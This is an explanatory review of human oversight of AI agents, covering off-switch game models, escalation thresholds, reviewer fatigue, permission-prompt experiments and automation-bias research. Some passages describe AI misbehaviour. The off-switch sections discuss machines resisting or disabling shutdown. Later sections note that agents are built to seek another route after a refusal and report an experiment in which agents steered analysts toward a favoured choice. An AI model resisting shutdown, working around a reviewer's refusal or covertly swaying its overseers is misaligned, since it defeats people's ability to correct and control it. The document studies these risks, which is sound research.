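Rob may be right not to ask if he has good reason to be 90% sure, since a veto from an unreliable Alice may well be a mistake. Neth accepts this where Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the appeal of the game was that designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, because the robot would always defer. If it defers only when its starting beliefs are right, designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. The danger is greatest with permanent changes, which is also when people would most want the robot to ask. In another of Russell's examples, a robot is confident in a plan that would stop climate change and turn the sky orange forever.

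Programming errors cause a related problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) In half of the faulty cases, the machine takes an action that loses the person 50, whatever she orders. This 5% chance lowers her average payoff by 2.5, and because her payoff can never exceed 2, she loses overall. A shutdown button doesn't help if the machine weighs her order against its own faulty reward calculations. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button, her average payoff can be 0.9, but this fails too if the machine can avoid the situations where the button works.

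The assumption that the person knows as much as the machine is also doubtful for AI agents. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it and gave an example about deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. Each combination is equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

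| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and accept on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because legacy code does little damage when it fails and she can infer from any request that the code is modern. So even a perfectly rational person can gain from being asked less. The assistant could instead tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that she can safely make every decision if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, but that a limited channel can sometimes make it defer less.

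According to Garber and colleagues, *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave) showed that the main results also fail when the human's answers aren't free. In the confident hotel case, Rob books at once if the cost of asking is above 0.5.

An article on the forum LessWrong, *updated deference*, raises a more speculative objection. It argues that a machine able to work out people's preferences by observing them would eventually have no reason to defer. A capable enough machine might foresee this and resist being switched off from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves named other sources of information as an important limitation.

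The game's central insight holds despite these objections. Doubt about what people want gives a machine a reason to ask, and overconfidence removes that reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine without uncertainty will disable its off switch. But none of this guarantees that a real system will wait. As Neth points out, nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. For coding agents, it is safer to rely on a permission prompt in the surrounding program, which works whatever the model's incentives.

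### Escalation thresholds

The usual rule for choosing which cases to escalate is a threshold, a level of confidence below which the agent asks. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold for a simple case, in which the person is always right. If the agent acts, the average cost is its chance of being wrong times the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is the person's labour. The two are equal when

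confidence = 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost)

With a labour cost of 1 and an error cost of 5, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 80% sure. If an error costs 60, the threshold rises to 98.3%.

Most reviewers are not always right, and that changes the threshold more than one might expect. Rearranging the cost formula to isolate p shows that review pays when

p > (B·f + k + w) ÷ (L·d + B·f)

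Suppose k + w is 0.5 and the other values are as before. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should escalate anything with more than a 0.8% chance of harm. With the reviewer who catches 13.6%, it should escalate only above 9.5%. If the agent escalates more cases to make up for weak review, most of the extra cases will cost more than they save.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for a junior AI agent that can escalate its task to a more senior one. The junior should escalate when its confidence in its own answer is below a threshold. That threshold is the senior's reliability, minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error, plus the cost of the junior's remaining work divided by the cost of an error. If the senior is right 95% of the time, escalating costs 3, an error costs 60 and the remaining work costs 1, the threshold is about 92%. If the senior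 is right only 70% of the time and the costs are the same, it falls to about 67%.

All these thresholds depend on the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of answers that are right only 90% of the time. With an error cost of 60, it will act when it should ask, and each such decision will cost 6 on average, while asking would cost 1. The agent that deleted the remote branches might well have been confident that it had understood the request.

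An agent's confidence should not be the only trigger for a human check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates to a person if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions don't require the agent to recognise its own mistake but, like any fixed rule, they also send the person many harmless actions.

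### Reviewers who tire

The formulas above treat each review separately, which assumes that a reviewer's hundredth decision is as good as her first. If she tires, each request also makes her less likely to catch later errors. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the consequences for a coding agent.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 agent actions by hand, choosing mostly hard cases. Of these, 42 were safe and 83 were dangerous: 52 needed approval and 31 needed to be blocked. Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

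The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before fatigue starts | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass at full escalation |
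|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With capacity for 25 reviews, escalating every request lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 35 at the best escalation rate. That rate still sends the reviewer 80 requests, far more than they can handle while fresh. The extra reviews help because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions that automatic approval would let through. The requests least likely to be dangerous are the best ones to approve automatically, since reviewing them uses up attention that riskier requests need.

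Suppose the reviewer has passed 25 requests and ten more actions are waiting, each with an expected loss of 6. Adding one request ahead of them lowers the chance of catching each by two percentage points, which raises the total expected loss by 10 × 6 × 0.02 = 1.2. An extra review worth 0.546 would therefore do more harm than good, even if it took no time. Before Turan took fatigue into account, however, the policy with the lowest expected loss was to escalate almost everything. He had set the loss from running an action that should have been blocked at 50 and the loss from a false alarm at 1.

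Turan chose a formula for reviewer fatigue and tested it without human participants, so the finding that less escalation can be safer follows directly from how he modeled the reviewer. The simulation shows how much fatigue could matter if people tire roughly like this, but it doesn't establish that a real team should escalate 64% of its agent's actions. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, so the reported shares of dangerous actions that pass are probably too low for this set of actions.

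The labels are uncertain too. Turan had a language model judge the same actions in three reviewer roles, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three reviewers agreed only moderately, and their majority view matched his labels 74% of the time. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. A team would have to decide what counts as harm before applying the cost formula.

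### What review costs a bank

Labour can be the largest part of an agent's running costs. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide for business leaders, reports that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites this figure, which covers less than it might seem to.

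The guide's cost split applies to an agent that performs a customer service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge, "frequently" account for another 20 to 25% of variable costs, which are those that rise with each run of the agent. The percentages therefore leave out cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The guide doesn't explain how the consultancy measured the shares or how many banks it looked at. According to the guide, tokens cost much more in tasks such as writing code, so the split wouldn't apply to a coding agent.

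Human review can cost more than the tokens a system uses, even if people check only a few runs. For opening customers' accounts, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that each review takes $10 of an expert's time, experts review 15% of runs, and each run uses 50 cents' worth of tokens. Review then costs an average of $1.50 per run, or 75% of the combined cost. If experts reviewed every run, review would account for 95%.

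Review can take up a large share of spending without the bank overspending on it. In McKinsey's illustration of account opening, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from $50–150 to $10–30. To judge whether the oversight is worth it, the bank would need to know what errors it prevents, but the guide gives no figures for that.

McKinsey mainly suggests redesigning the work so that fewer cases need an expert and each review is simpler. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, another McKinsey report, on financial crime, repeats the 70 to 75% figure and proposes checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them. The report advises caution in regulated work, where the frequency of checks is a matter of compliance as well as efficiency.

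Random sampling lets the bank estimate how often the agent goes wrong in the runs that nobody checks. Without that estimate, the bank has no value for p and can't tell whether review is worth its cost. But sampling is an odd way to prevent harm, because under the cost formula, reviewing a random tenth of similar runs brings a tenth of the net gain from reviewing them all. If review is worth its cost, the bank should prevent harm by checking every run its reviewers have time for, starting with the riskiest. Otherwise, it should check no runs for that purpose.

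## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

People miss a large share of the errors in the machine output they review. In recent experiments with AI agents, reviewers caught between about 14% and 76% of planted errors, depending on how rare the errors were, what the screen showed and what else the reviewers had to do. The cost formula uses the lowest detection rate, 13.6%.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

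That figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

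Only 143 testers blocked the command. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode's automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

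These results are discouraging for the idea that people can catch what an automated reviewer misses. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, about 5%. Blocking a command whenever either a tester or the reviewer objected would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. If testers and the reviewer made unrelated mistakes, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116, so both probably found some of the same commands hard to judge.

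The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but most of the failure was already present early on, before testers had much chance to tire. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command late, or whether its timing was random. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, those who saw it late may have been less careful from the start.

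With 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but their behaviour may not represent ordinary work, where the rate could be higher or lower. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A programmer working on a familiar project has more at stake and knows better what a command should touch. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the branch deletion described earlier.

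Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify a change to its own product. Its announcement doesn't list the commands or give a false rejection rate for either side. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the experiment shows that these testers missed a lot, but not that the automated reviewer has better judgment overall.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

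The developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his blog that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly, but he noted that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

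People did better in the closest comparable study. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But reviewing was the volunteers' only task, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of other work and saw only one dangerous command per session, which is closer to how most people encounter an agent's mistakes.

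### Errors in finished code

A dangerous command is visible on the screen, but an error in finished work may show up only if someone tests the right case. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Looks Fine to Me* by having 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short Python tasks.

The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and had a visible defect in two. Participants had to run a set of basic checks and could hand in their work only if it passed. Code with a silent defect passed these checks but broke one of the written requirements. Code with a visible defect failed them, and a comment described the problem. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

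Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that people readily identified the visible defects, but give no detection rate for them. That rate would mean little, because failed checks revealed the visible defects and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed.

In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance above zero and know something was wrong. Nine of 12 people solved that task. In another, the agent merged overlapping classes in the same room but also wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and one of 12 people solved it. Success rates varied so much between tasks that the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers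 chose to plant.

People rarely failed because they had done nothing. The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
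| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The most common failure was to check the work without checking anything relevant. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant. If a log had recorded only whether the reviewer ran a test, nearly all of these tasks would have appeared properly supervised.

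Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first round, the researchers showed them which of their solutions had failed, but average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Self-rated thoroughness was somewhat more informative, since participants who caught one silent defect and missed another tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

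Programming skill mattered more than experience with agentic tools, which made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, so the gap doesn't prove that reading for longer would have helped participants fix the defects they missed.

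### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Programmers who use agents have to check both the code and the actions an agent takes while writing it. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that care in checking either the code or the actions didn't reliably carry over to the other.

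The survey asked how often developers approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other 97 who answered, 65 (67%) did. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, though a sample of this size can't rule out a modest link.

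Some of these approvals may have been sensible. The 61% would include a developer who approves familiar web requests without close review but studies every deletion. Developers approved internet and external-tool access without close review most often (36%) and the reading of secrets or other sensitive files least often (21%), so they distinguished somewhat by risk. The answers are also self-reported, and people may not remember how closely they read a prompt.

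Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the association remained. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to be less careful in reviewing the requests they still received.

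Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed in a file, were less likely to let through four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Permission prompts often give them nothing concrete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave them too little information, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the reports can't show how often review works.

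In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), developers said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or haste, and designers shouldn't read it as growing trust. The paper also notes that agents are built to look for another route after a refusal, so a reviewer who catches a harmful action may have to catch it again in a different form.

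### Vigilance, complacency and bias

Psychologists studied these failures long before AI agents existed, and they distinguish several causes.

Vigilance decline means that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), a study prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial and reported the occasional double step. They missed more as the session went on. They had no advice from a machine to trust or distrust, so watching alone was enough to produce the decline.

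Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they were good at noticing failures. Complacency thus seems to depend on having other tasks, which is also when people are most likely to want automation.

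Dissanayake and colleagues may have seen the same effect over a much shorter period. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the person follows bad advice although other instruments contradict it. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested for both in a flight simulation and found that crews of two made them about as often as people working alone.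 Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because bad advice at least gives a trained person something to question.

People can also do worse with bad advice than with no advice. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". Some saw AI suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. These participants said "I don't know" far less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

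Experts can be influenced too. In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farmers. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had told each agent to favour a randomly chosen one. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% credited them to the AI.

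Both options were defensible and the agents were told not to misrepresent the data, so the analysts weren't making errors in the sense used so far, and accepting a good argument isn't bias. The agents' preferences also had less effect on the final advice. Analysts recommended expanding the programme in 54% of cases when the agent favoured it and in 36% when it didn't, a difference that TecnoAndroid reports was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The experiment still suggests that a reviewer who has worked alongside an agent may no longer have an independent opinion to check it against.

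Each cause calls for a different response. Rest breaks and shorter shifts address vigilance decline, but they won't help a fresh reviewer who trusts the machine too much. Occasional visible failures may counter complacency. To counter automation bias, reviewers need evidence that didn't come from the machine and a reason to look at it. Approval fatigue probably has more than one of these causes. Anthropic's testers became more tired and more used to harmless prompts as their sessions went on, so we can't tell which contributed more to the fall from 17% to 5%.

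### Do human corrections help?

Even a reviewer who catches errors can make results worse by changing decisions that were right. Under the cost formula, if every mistake costs the same and review is free, she helps only if

p·d > (1 − p)·f

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors, she raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. She cancels that gain if she also changes more than about 2.1% of the correct answers to wrong ones. If the machine is wrong only 1% of the time and she still corrects 40% of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.4%. A reviewer who improved accuracy can therefore start to reduce it after the machine is upgraded, even if she works exactly as before.

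*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Adding AI tended to help when people were the better partner, while adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better. Combinations did worst in tasks that involved choosing between options and showed more promise in creating content, such as writing. Approving an agent's action is a choice between options, so it falls in the less promising group.

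This result doesn't settle whether to keep a human check, because most of the pooled experiments measured average accuracy, which doesn't account for how large a loss each error would cause.

Court decisions provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. In many American courts, an algorithm scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and the judge can override its recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Banning overrides would lose the contribution of those judges, though encouraging every judge to override would probably lead to worse decisions.

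The available field evidence on AI agents shows when people override them but not whether they were right to. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The companion drafts a report with a verdict and, in some cases, a recommendation that the analyst can keep or strike out. Analysts who struck out the recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of the draft, compared with 97.2% for those who kept it. They evidently treated the write-up and the judgment separately. A company that measured analysts' trust by how much text they kept would have missed nearly all the disagreement.

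Analysts also decided many of the alerts that the companion marked uncertain. Of 40 such alerts, they closed 26 as benign and left 12 uncertain. The benign closures may have been good calls based on knowledge of the network, or attempts to clear the queue. The verdicts are partly a matter of judgment, so there is no settled truth to score them against. The count of struck recommendations would also omit a missed attack, the error that a security team fears most, if both the companion and the analyst dismissed it. When the companion labels an alert benign, it recommends nothing, so the analyst has nothing to strike out.

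### Showing the consequence of an action

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval prompt would help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the file name looks harmless, but an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices the user wanted to keep private.

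The researchers gave 20 people each of four versions of the screen. The last version quoted the user's original instruction and had a sentence on what the file contained and where it would go, with links to the evidence. It didn't include a judgment on whether the action broke the rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
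| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests at every step, but they also approved fewer sound ones, so they might simply have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from the ability to tell sound requests from unsafe ones, which it measures as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of unsafe requests blocked, F is the share of sound requests blocked, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Rejecting more of everything raises both terms and leaves d′ about the same. Here d′ rose from about 1.26 with the short description to about 1.77 with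 the consequence statement, so these reviewers did judge better.

Review can do more harm than good even when reviewers judge better. With the values used earlier for the deletion (a loss of 60, a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of harm), review is worth 1.95 with the short description and about 3.28 with the consequence statement, before counting labour and delay. If only 1% of actions are harmful, those values fall to about −0.56 and −0.95. The consequence statement does worse here because it leads reviewers to block more sound requests. People who see fewer unsafe requests would probably reject less often than these volunteers did, which would make the losses smaller.

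Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the gain from rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Reviewers saw only correct statements, but in a separate test the program that produces them detected only 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer who relies on it is unlikely to notice the rest.

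### Judging first, test errors and fewer requests

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that force people to stop and think. People relied less on wrong AI advice with these designs than when they were simply shown explanations. However, participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company whose users can switch such a feature off has to take seriously the risk that they will.

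People may abandon an early opinion when a persuasive agent disagrees with it. Some of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment had stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Their first judgment gave them something to compare with the agent's advice, and without it the researchers couldn't have seen the agent's influence. But the agent could discuss the matter with them at length, unlike a system that only displays one recommendation. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered a single task, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

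Managers can also plant test errors to keep reviewers alert, as airports do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Dissanayake and colleagues came close to testing this, though it wasn't their aim. After participants learned how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first round. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements, and they interpreted the results better, though they were no more likely to check the code than before. Practice with the tasks could explain some of this improvement. If one success is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, an occasional test error won't keep people alert for long.

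Test errors also give an organisation its own estimate of d, even if they don't change anyone's behaviour. Anthropic's swapped prompt gave such an estimate for its testers, and a company could do the same with its own staff, as long as approving the fake request has no effect. It should also plant sound but unusual requests, or it will learn nothing about false rejections.

The most popular proposal in the industry is to ask people for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. All three companies sell agents, and customers prefer agents that interrupt them less, but the argument is sound within limits. Turan made the same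 case with a simulation, using a fatigue formula he chose himself.

The 1,053-tester experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests would have a limited effect. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, removing it would raise a tired reviewer's detection rate from about 5% to only about 17%. Selecting requests well might help more, because a larger share of those the reviewer sees would be dangerous. Half the requests shown to Hossain's volunteers were unsafe, and the volunteers caught 45% of those even with the plainest prompt, but they differed from Anthropic's testers in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. A direct test would give similar reviewers the same dangerous command, once among ten routine requests and once among several hundred.

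## What does long supervision do to the supervisor?

People who supervise a reliable machine for long periods tend to get worse at taking over from it. Within a single session they lose track of what the machine is doing, and over months or years they may lose the skill to do its job. Laboratory experiments support the first effect fairly well. The evidence for the second is thinner, and very little of it concerns AI agents.

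### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic argument, made by Lisanne Bainbridge in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that automating a plant can make its human operators' problems worse. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied how people control industrial processes.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may see operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

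Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more data than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

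Taking over requires three things that automation erodes. The first is manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who stops practising starts to do the same. The second is knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people retain by using it. The third is awareness of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire this, but someone responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

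Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than an ordinary shift requires, after less practice. The first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

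Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot corrected for the loss, so the pilot didn't notice it until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

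Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies and doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how much worse takeovers become. Its argument also applies less to systems that can simply stop, which an agent tidying an office server can usually do but an aircraft in flight can't. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended that the machine shut itself down.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The out-of-the-loop problem is a reduced ability to understand and take over a process after a machine has been running it. Researchers usually explain it through situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises that the lane is blocked, and expects the car alongside to pull across.

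Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the explanation with a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation, helped participants choose a route. The researchers compared five arrangements, in which participants decided alone, received advice, approved the system's choice before it took effect (human-in-the-loop control), had a chance to veto it (human-on-the-loop control), or left the decision entirely to the system. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

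After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and those who had worked under partial automation had less difficulty. People under automation could still report the basic facts, but they understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from working out the answer to passively receiving it. The loss appeared within one short session, so it can't have been a gradual decay of skill.

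Air traffic control experiments had similar results. The 2017 review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites a study in which controllers who only watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In a Texas Tech University thesis, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, 72 people each controlled simulated traffic with one of four kinds of automated help. When the automation was unreliable, people whose system analysed the traffic, chose actions or carried them out took longer to spot a coming collision than people whose system only gathered information. Those who took longer also knew less about the aircraft's altitudes and destinations.

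But more involvement doesn't always mean more awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 students remove moving targets from a screen under ten levels of automation. In some trials they froze the simulation to ask the students what was going on. In others the automation failed three times, for a minute each. They reported that students recovered less well from the failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions. Yet students had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer chose between options for them, perhaps because that left them more attention for the screen.

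### More automation and worse recovery

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm seemed most likely when a system went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. On the ten-level scale, that could happen as low as level 4, where the computer suggests one option and the person still decides.

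This trade-off is usually called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. More automation can still be worthwhile. If it saves £1 on each normal run and the machine fails once in 1,000 runs, it saves money on average as long as the worse recovery adds less than £999 to the cost of each failure. If failures become ten times rarer, that limit rises to £9,999. However, rarer failures also give people less practice and less reason to stay attentive, so each failure may cost more.

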